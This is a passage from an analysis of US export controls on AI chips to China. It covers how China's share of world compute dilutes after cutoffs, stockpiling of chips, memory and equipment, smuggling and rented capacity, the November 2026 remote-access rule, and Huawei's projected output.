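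A country's compute can grow even while its share of the world total falls sharply. In the illustration with a fixed flow share of 3 per cent, the country starts with 15 of the world's 100 units. After three years its share has fallen from 15 to 3.6 per cent, but the world stock has grown to 1,563 units, so the country has about 56 units, almost four times as many as it started with.

A country's absolute amount of compute determines which models it can train or run, while the share and the ratio show whether it can keep up with its rivals. An export control may therefore leave a country far behind its rivals but still able to reach any given level of AI ability, though perhaps later.

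### Where the model fails

Growth is less steady than the equation assumes. Epoch AI's estimates imply a turnover rate of about 1.6 in the last quarter of 2023, when the A800 and H800 became subject to controls. At that rate, the excess share would halve in about five months. The true rate was probably lower, since the data leave out older chips. But that quarter was near the end of the H100 surge, and a cutoff at such a time lowers a country's share faster than the long-run average suggests.

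Large deliveries arrive in bursts. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents for Google in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the tracked chips sold worldwide by the end of 2023. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. A country cut off just before a new generation arrives in volume would lose share faster than one cut off during a lull.

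The calculation with old and new chips still works despite this unevenness. If the flow share has been constant since the cutoff, the result depends on what fraction of the world's stock is newer than the cutoff, not on how the stock reached that point.

Because of delivery delays, working capacity starts to fall later than sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI uses start operating between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records their sale. If the delay were one quarter in every country, the country in the illustration would have 8.6 per cent of operating compute after a year, instead of 7.3 per cent. If it were two quarters, the country would have 10.2 per cent. The control would appear weaker than it was until the rest of the world's new chips were running.

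The delay between a chip's sale and its use could also differ between countries. If a shortage of electricity kept American chips in storage while Chinese chips went straight into use, sales figures would understate China's share of the compute in operation. This gap would shrink if the stored chips eventually came online, but it would persist if the backlog kept growing as fast as sales.

The result also depends on how well the H100e reflects the work chips do. Li's growth rates imply a turnover rate of about 1.6 for agentic inference, compared with about 1.06 for 8-bit compute. If the country in the illustration received 3 per cent of new capacity by either measure, after a year it would have 5.4 per cent of the world's agentic inference capacity and about 7.2 per cent of the world's 8-bit compute.

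An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a much smaller difference between types of work. It modelled how much text the world's Blackwell chips could produce and projected growth of about 3.4 times a year for both short and long requests. That analysis extended general trends in computing and memory speed, whereas Li rated the chips that companies had sold. Li's method is better suited to measuring an existing stock, but the two results differ so much that a single figure for agentic turnover deserves little confidence.

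The flow share also depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024. Their combined arithmetic speed was 144,000 H100e, about 5 per cent of the total for all the H100s and H200s it sold that year. But each H20 has faster memory than an H100, so their combined memory speed was at least 30 per cent of the total for those H100s and H200s. A country that buys many such chips can have a falling share of the world's arithmetic speed and a rising share of its memory speed in the same year, and the two shares can reach their lowest points on different dates.

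## Stockpiling chips and components before a control takes effect

How far a country's share of world compute falls after a cutoff depends partly on the chips and components it owns when the cutoff begins. Buyers often have time to add to that stock legally, because American controls tend to be rumoured and then publicly announced before they take effect.

Chinese buyers had at least four months to prepare for the US control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the plan leaked before the rule was announced. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the leak came nearly six months before the rule, while CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* dates it to August 2024. The US government announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, so buyers knew the exact terms for the last four weeks.

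Sellers also have reasons to hurry. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), describes Japanese equipment makers earning extra on rushed Chinese orders while their American competitors were already shut out.

### What a buyer can store

An AI chip starts as one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of HBM to make a finished accelerator. A buyer can stockpile any of these parts, or the equipment that makes them.

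| Stored item | How it ages | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Newer chips overtake them, and they wear with use | Servers, networks, electricity, software |
| Processor dies | Little physical decay in storage, but the design gets older | HBM and packaging, then everything a finished chip needs |
| HBM | Little physical decay in storage, but newer processors may need a newer kind | Matching dies and packaging |
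| Chipmaking equipment | Slowly, over many years of production | Spare parts, materials, engineers, and tools for every other step |

Finished chips add to a country's stock as soon as they arrive, while dies and memory add to its flow of new chips later, when they are assembled. Epoch AI found a nine-month doubling time for new compute. At that rate, a die stored for nine months makes up about half as large a share of the world's additions when it enters service as it would have if used immediately.

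### The Nvidia chips China bought in time

The table below gives ChinaTalk's 2026 count of the Nvidia chips that China bought legally before each control. The last column compares these figures with a world stock of 20 million H100e.

| Chip | Sold to China until | Number | H100e | Share of 2026 world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 0.3% |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 0.2% |
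| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 0.6% |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1.1% |

The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, unlike the other three, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. Many of these purchases were probably ordinary business rather than stockpiling, but the buyer's motive doesn't affect China's share of compute.

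The A100s, A800s and H800s together equal about 217,000 H100e, or 1.1 per cent of the 2026 stock. They were a much larger share when China finished buying them. Epoch AI counts roughly 1.6 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2023, and an older Epoch AI series on Nvidia's chips implies about 0.3 million more from chips sold before 2022. China's chips were therefore about 11 per cent of a world stock of 1.9 million H100e.

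Dilution alone thus cut the share of this batch to about a tenth of its former size in little more than two years.

The H100e figure understates the value of the H20s, which together have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. IFP cites an estimate that an H20 is about 20 per cent faster than an H100 at inference. For running models, the H20s were by far the most valuable batch of chips that China bought legally.

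Chinese companies also bought H20s faster as the control approached. Subtracting the 963,000 sold in 2024 from ChinaTalk's count leaves around 530,000 for 2025. If they all arrived before the April cutoff, sales ran at about 160,000 a month, up from 108,000 a month in the last quarter of 2024. Fear of a ban may explain only part of the increase, since Reuters linked a jump in orders in February 2025 to companies adopting DeepSeek's models.

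The evidence of a rush for the H800 is weaker. Sales rose from about 7,400 in the first quarter of 2023 to 56,800 in the third, but the chip was new and H100 sales were also rising steeply elsewhere. The quarterly figures also could not show a last-minute rush, because Epoch AI spreads Nvidia's reported sales evenly over each period.

### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei mainly stockpiled parts. In 2020 the United States cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei got around this by ordering through shell companies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, and that Huawei now had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. IFP's figure is over 3 million, but it covers dies for Chinese companies' AI work in general.

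The orders broke American export rules, so the dies are not grandfathered. By contrast, CSIS says Huawei had ample time to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally before the December 2024 rule, mostly from Samsung, though possibly also through shell companies. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, and that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement.

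Huawei's better chip, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies, and the estimates by Patel and colleagues imply eight stacks of HBM. The number of working chips that Huawei can make is

910Cs = min(dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8) × packaging yield

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers and packaging yield is the fraction of chips that survive assembly. CSIS's industry sources put the yield at roughly 75 per cent in early 2025. With 2.9 million dies and 13 million stacks, Huawei has enough dies for 1.45 million chips and enough memory for about 1.6 million. Dies are the limit, and about 1.1 million working 910Cs come out.

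SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, then added more dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2.5 million in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That brings the total to 5.4 million dies, enough for 2.7 million 910Cs, but the memory still covers only 1.6 million of those chips. More than 2 million dies would therefore add nothing to China's compute until Huawei found more HBM.

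This calculation treats every die as part of a 910C and ignores chips Huawei had already made, but the published forecast for 2025 supported the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends that year, although it could have made 1,175,000 with enough memory.

In September 2025 they predicted that the foreign HBM would run out by the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that the stockpile was more than 10 million stacks and would run out during 2026. It also estimated that the remaining Samsung memory and the HBM smuggled in 2025 were together enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs.

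A rough count supports the later date. If a 910B has half as much memory as a 910C, the Ascends that Patel and colleagues list for 2024 and 2025 contain about 8 million stacks. Stacks lost in failed packages could raise the total used to about 10.5 million. That would leave about 2.5 million of the 13 million stacks for 2026, or fewer if other Chinese chip designers also used some.

The remaining memory had also become harder to use. Most of it was HBM2E, an older type that does not fit the Ascend 950DT, the HBM version of Huawei's 2026 chip, so Huawei could use it only by continuing to make the 910C. For another version, the 950PR, Huawei apparently chose slower memory that Chinese factories could supply in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR will make up half of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei produces in 2026. The HBM shortage therefore lowered the quality of Huawei's chips as well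 as limiting their number.

Even so, the components provided more compute than the finished chips. ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, nominally equal to roughly 700,000 H100e, compared with 441,000 H100e for all the Nvidia chips in the table above. Huawei could not have made most of those Ascends without foreign memory, and it made many of them with TSMC dies.

### Chipmaking equipment

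Equipment ages the most slowly of the four and keeps producing after a control begins. According to CSIS, before the Dutch government restricted exports of lithography machines in 2023, SMIC had bought enough of them to print circuits on 85,000 advanced silicon wafers a month, but it was still short of American tools for steps such as etching and inspection. Two other Chinese manufacturers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools legally and never used some of them. CSIS's source described this strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". By early 2025 they and a Huawei factory had passed equipment on to SMIC, which then expected to raise its output of 7-nanometre wafers from 20,000 to 50,000 a month. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend chips, which CSIS thinks unlikely, it could make about 800,000 working dies a month. At that rate it would match Huawei's whole TSMC stockpile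 in three or four months, though the dies would still need memory.

### Does short notice limit stockpiling?

CSIS calls the handling of the HBM rule an "egregious failure" and compares it to an attack without the surprise. The figures support much of this criticism. The 7 million stacks that Samsung supplied in the final month were enough for about 650,000 working 910Cs, or 500,000 H100e, if Huawei had enough dies. That is more than all the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s combined.

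Even if the rule had taken effect on the day it was announced, Chinese buyers would still have had about 6 million stacks, some of them bought during the months of rumours. Short notice prevents stockpiling only if the plan stays secret until the announcement.

The H20 control came with much less formal warning. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips by IFP's estimate. On 9 April, the day Nvidia learned that it needed a licence, NPR reported that the Trump administration had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. Even if all of them went towards these orders, more than $11 billion worth, or about 950,000 chips, had not arrived when the control took effect.

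Even with longer notice, Chinese buyers might not have received all of these chips. Nvidia was already selling everything it could make, so extra H20s for China would have used capacity that it needed for other customers. Samsung, by contrast, had failed to win much business from Western makers of AI chips, and it probably had memory to spare. A few weeks' notice therefore matters most when the seller has unsold stock and few other buyers.

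Secrecy also does little to prevent stockpiling if suppliers in other countries can keep selling. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or not at all. A surprise American rule then immediately stops sales by American companies but gives Chinese buyers another six months to order from Japanese and Dutch competitors.

Advance notice also matters little when the buyer is willing to break the rules. Huawei had been under restrictions for years when it obtained the TSMC dies, and it was able to get them because TSMC failed to identify the real customer. Better customer checks would have done more to prevent that stockpile than a shorter notice period.

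Finally, companies can stockpile even when no particular rule is pending. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on an American blacklist, but it still had not been listed by September 2025. If a government often imposes controls without warning, buyers may learn to keep large reserves all the time. Those reserves cost money and may become obsolete before anyone needs them, but they make the next surprise control less effective.

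### Does stockpiling only delay a control?

Stockpiling finished chips mostly just delays a control's effect. In the earlier example, a country's share of new compute falls from 15 to 3 per cent. Suppose the country doubles its purchases in the three months before the cutoff, at the expense of other buyers. At the current rate of growth in world compute, it would hold about 18.4 per cent of the world's stock at the cutoff instead of 15. Its share would fall back to 15 per cent about three months later, and would then decline as it would have without stockpiling, but three months late.

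The extra chips also do little to raise the country's lowest share of the stock. If its share of new compute recovers by 35 per cent a year, its share of the stock reaches its low roughly two months later, at about 6.1 per cent instead of 5.8. A country would need to bring forward years of purchases to change these results much, and few sellers could deliver that many advanced chips at once.

The claim is less reliable for components. A stockpile of parts can keep a factory running, and if it lasts until a domestic supplier is ready, the control may never cause the intended shortage.

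Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM apparently did not last until Chinese-made HBM could replace it. The stockpile lasted into 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will support only about 240,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to make 653,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025. If the stockpile had lasted until Chinese HBM output was much larger, which may take until 2028, the December 2024 control might have had little visible effect on Huawei's production.

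The claim is more clearly wrong for equipment. Stockpiled machines make new chips every year, so they can raise a country's share of new compute for as long as they run, whereas a stored chip becomes a smaller part of the world's stock each year. The benefit of the machines shrinks if foreign factories expand and improve faster, but it does not end on a particular date, as the benefit of an HBM stockpile does.

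Even a temporary supply of chips can have lasting effects. The more Chinese developers run their models on Ascends, the more faults they expose in Huawei's software, and Huawei can use what it learns when designing its next chips. DeepSeek's H800s are now a tiny part of the world's compute, but the company still has the V3 model it trained on them and the experience of training it.

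## Chips and rented compute obtained after the controls

The Nvidia chips China bought before October 2023 are now a minor part of the compute its companies use. They equal about 217,000 H100e, less than 8 per cent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counted in spring 2026. Most of the rest came later: weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, and capacity rented in other countries. A forecast based only on how the original stockpile ages would miss most of what determines China's share.

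### How long a new batch delays the decline

A delivery of new chips immediately raises a country's share of the world's compute stock, but the gain fades. In the earlier illustration, a country receives 3 per cent of the world's new compute after a cutoff and holds 4.6 per cent of the world's stock two years later. If it then obtains one extra batch equal to 2 per cent of the world's stock, its share rises to about 6.6 per cent and takes nine or ten months to fall back to 4.6 per cent. A year earlier, when its share was 7.3 per cent and falling fast, a batch of the same size relative to the world's stock would have delayed the decline by only four or five months.

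Regular deliveries have a larger effect because they raise the level the stock share is falling towards. If the country's flow share rose from 3 to 5 per cent and stayed there, its stock share would eventually settle at 5 per cent. But at the current rate of growth, deliveries would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep the flow share at 5 per cent.

### The H200

An H200 counts as one H100e, over six times as much as an H20. Chinese companies could not buy H200s legally until the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would approve sales to selected customers. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

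One reason for the change was a worry that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, which would make the controls less useful. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei was falling further behind. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He used high estimates of Huawei's output, so the true date could be later.

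McGuire's scenario also shows how quickly a given chip model loses importance. He estimated that the 3 million H200s would make up about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. For 2027 he assumed 4.5 million, but these would make up only 3 per cent of that year's total because most of Nvidia's other chips would be newer and faster.

Even so, 3 million H200s would have made a large difference in 2026. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the start of the year, and at the current rate of growth it will have about 50 million by the end. The H200s would have been a tenth of the 30 million added. Chips inside China made up about 9 per cent of the world's stock, so the H200s alone could have held that share steady for a year.

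By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, with a ceiling of 100,000 chips per firm. But AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. In late August, the Chinese news report *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (凤凰网, 2026) said that ByteDance and Tencent had recently received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put H200 sales to China at less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue.

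By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the main remaining obstacle was Beijing. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes. Beijing kept most of the H200s out, so its wish to depend less on American technology looks genuine. McGuire had thought its earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips.

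On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer sending chips of the H200's generation to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter just ended. That was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia announced that day. China had provided 20 to 25 per cent of the company's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire.

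Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two quarters to October came to less than $3.3 billion, which is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If those sales covered all the chips, the average price was under $5,500, yet Chinese companies had paid about $12,000 each for H20s, which are much weaker. Reuters' sources may have overestimated the number, or many of the chips may have been sold earlier or reached Hong Kong through other sellers. The figure of 600,000 is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how many chips licensed sales have brought to Hong Kong.

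### What the Hong Kong chips would add

If Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s, the compute inside China would rise by about a third from ChinaTalk's spring count of 1.8 million H100e. Measuring the H200s in H100e understates their value for memory-heavy work. By Nvidia's specifications, their combined memory speed equals that of about 860,000 H100s, but this is less than half the combined memory speed of the H20s China already owns.

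The pile of H200s is small compared with the world's stock of chips. Google received over three times as much compute from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 alone as that pile provides. The table assumes that all the H200s come into use at the end of 2026 and that a tenth of the world's chips go out of use each year.

| End of year | Share of world stock if yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold | Share if yearly additions grow only 1.3-fold from 2027 |
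|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2027 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 2028 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If the same chips had been running at the start of 2026, they would have made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but by the end of the year their share would have fallen to roughly the same 1.2 per cent. Although storing chips in a warehouse hardly changes China's share once they are running, China loses the work they could have done in the meantime.

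Chinese companies have also ordered a weaker chip that complies with the American rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. According to McGuire's comparison, the most powerful chip allowed under the American thresholds is about a ninth as fast as an H200. At that speed, 3 million cards would add about 330,000 H100e. This estimate is rough, since graphics cards can fall under different limits and the companies may not receive everything they ordered.

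### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3 per cent of the world's stock and about a third of the compute inside China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have made up most of the compute inside China.

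Epoch AI estimated the smuggling total from both the supply side and the demand side. For the supply side, it collected indictments and news investigations about chips that had gone missing or were allegedly diverted to China. The chips in these reports came to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

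For its demand-side estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an even wider range. The final estimate combines both methods, with more weight on the supply side.

The supply-side evidence rests mostly on two of a dozen cases, which account for about nine tenths of the alleged compute. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the scheme covered $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case reached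 China.

Epoch AI compared its results with two earlier estimates, by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and by ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
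| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree better on the number of chips than on their computing power, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took part of its demand-side model from CNAS. An error by CNAS could therefore affect all three.

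Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2025, or 3 to 4 per cent of the compute the world added that year. Smuggling alone may therefore have given China about the same flow share as the country in the illustration gets from all its sources. Many of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which are better for long agentic tasks than anything China could buy legally.

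A later figure suggests more smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article dated 4 December, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This figure measures electrical power, so its value in H100e depends on the types of chip and on whether it includes servers and cooling. If it does, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 0.9 million H100e if all the chips were H200s, or 1.6 million if they were the newest Blackwells. If it covers only the chips, the total would be a little over twice as large.

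Even the lowest of these values is above Epoch AI's central estimate, but the estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025 and the SemiAnalysis figure may include most of another year. Nanos and colleagues don't give a starting date for their figure, and only paying customers can see the underlying model.

The public evidence in the same article comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of the gap has an innocent cause, since China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was first sent. The category also includes ordinary servers. But prices on some routes rose sharply in 2026 to between $350,000 and $450,000 per unit, which suggests that AI servers were being shipped.

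Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade will be worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, that would buy about 500,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. But some of the trade could be in licensed H200s, so the figure may not measure smuggling alone.

### Rented compute

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without bringing them into China. ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that they were renting about 1.03 million H100e in other countries, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. That was more than it attributed to smuggling, legal imports or Chinese factories. It added up likely ranges for known projects and an allowance for undiscovered ones. Southeast Asia contributed the most, and the largest single uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

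ChinaTalk calls this its least certain figure. The big American cloud companies would not tell it how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and even less is known about smaller providers. Its allowance for undiscovered projects is essentially a guess.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because data takes too long to travel between China and distant data centres. This is unconvincing, because almost all the time-sensitive traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre, and the developer can upload the training data beforehand. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

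Rented compute has advantages over a stockpile. The chips are often the newest available, the data centre's owner repairs them under warranty, and the customer can move to better ones when the contract ends. A customer who never rents more still has a shrinking share of the world's compute as the total grows.

Renting has the disadvantage that a government can stop it. If Chinese companies had lost all their rented capacity in spring 2026, their share of world compute would have dropped at once from about 14 to 9 per cent. Dilution would have taken about five months to cause the same drop, even if China had received no new chips. A ban on rentals removes part of the stock directly, so the delayed-effect claim applies much less to rented compute.

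### The November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to import.

The department narrowed this freedom with an interim final rule, issued on 16 November 2026 and effective on publication three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered,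 in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials will review applications case by case.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that linked data centres count together if they share work as one system. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run experiments or a modest service, but far too few in one place to train a frontier model.

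The rule also affects chips already installed. If a data centre abroad starts providing this much compute to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, it needs a licence for the new use. A data centre that was already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

That threat depends on the data centre needing more chips. An operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers, while one with no plans to expand has less to lose. The rule does not affect chips that Chinese companies own and run in China, including the grandfathered A100s and H800s.

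Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). For other companies, the licence requirement could slow both smuggling through these countries and the construction of new data centres for Chinese customers.

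Two gaps could preserve much of China's access. First, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the world's largest, so the rule's effect may depend heavily on how much of ByteDance's rented capacity officials accept as recommendation work. Second, Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and the new licence requirement appears not to cover chips that never leave the country.

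The trade reacted well before the February deadline. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese customers were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from 5 December, reports that SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, that would rent about 520,000 H100s for a year, or fewer under multi-year contracts.

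It is too early to know how much capacity Chinese companies will lose. The US government has yet to show how readily it will grant licences, and it could still change the rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027. If Chinese companies lost all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could replace almost 60 per cent of it, measured in H100e, but whether they do depends mainly on the Chinese government.

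## Domestic chip production and the date of the lowest share

If the US and China blocked all chip imports and rentals, all of China's new chips would come from its own factories. Their output would determine when China's flow share caught up with its stock share, at which point the stock share would stop falling.

Chips in China made up about 9 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, and Chinese factories supply less than half that share of new compute. As China's share of the stock shrinks, its factories need to supply a smaller share of new compute to stop the decline. China's share of the stock can therefore reach its lowest point while Chinese output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

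### Huawei's output up to 2028

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated a study of whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the total computing power is 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By this measure Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent.

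Older estimates are similar. On his middle assumptions, McGuire estimated that Huawei's output would be under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. IFP calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026.

Huawei will find it hard to repeat even its 2026 output, because much of it depends on a dwindling stockpile of foreign HBM. Its 2026 chips with Chinese-made HBM amount to only about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects production based on Chinese HBM to reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly eight times the 2026 figure. Nvidia's output would by then be nearly 100 million H100e, so Huawei would still make only about 1 per cent as much.

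### Memory and compute per gigabyte

Epoch AI divides the gap between the two companies into the amount of usable HBM each has and the amount of compute each puts beside a gigabyte of it:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its total compute is nearly 200 times Huawei's. In 2028 it has 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much total compute. The growing difference in compute per gigabyte cancels out most of Huawei's relative improvement in memory.

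The memory gap narrows because CXMT's HBM production is growing from almost nothing. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase the wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, adds a tenth as much. Epoch AI also expects both companies' yields to improve. It allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese designers compete for it.

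Compute per gigabyte depends mainly on the processor. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain about that far behind until at least 2030. Huawei can use larger dies or put more of them in a package, but both make defects more costly. It plans to stack layers of processor circuits in its AI chips, but not until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same.

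The ninefold figure for 2028 is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Huawei could not easily copy a design with less memory per unit of compute, because it would need more processor dies, and SMIC's output might then become the bottleneck.

Making far more chips is not a realistic alternative. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, McGuire calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Even assuming generous yields, that would take 11 million wafers, well over half of TSMC's annual output.

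Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using Chinese HBM to rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. China's share of the world's capacity for memory-heavy work may therefore stop falling earlier than its share of H100e.

Recent news about Chinese chip production is mixed. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that at its September conference Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 chip forward by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports a Huawei memory design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November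 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships. If so, even Epoch AI's figures for Chinese memory could be too high.

### From Huawei's output to a lowest-share date

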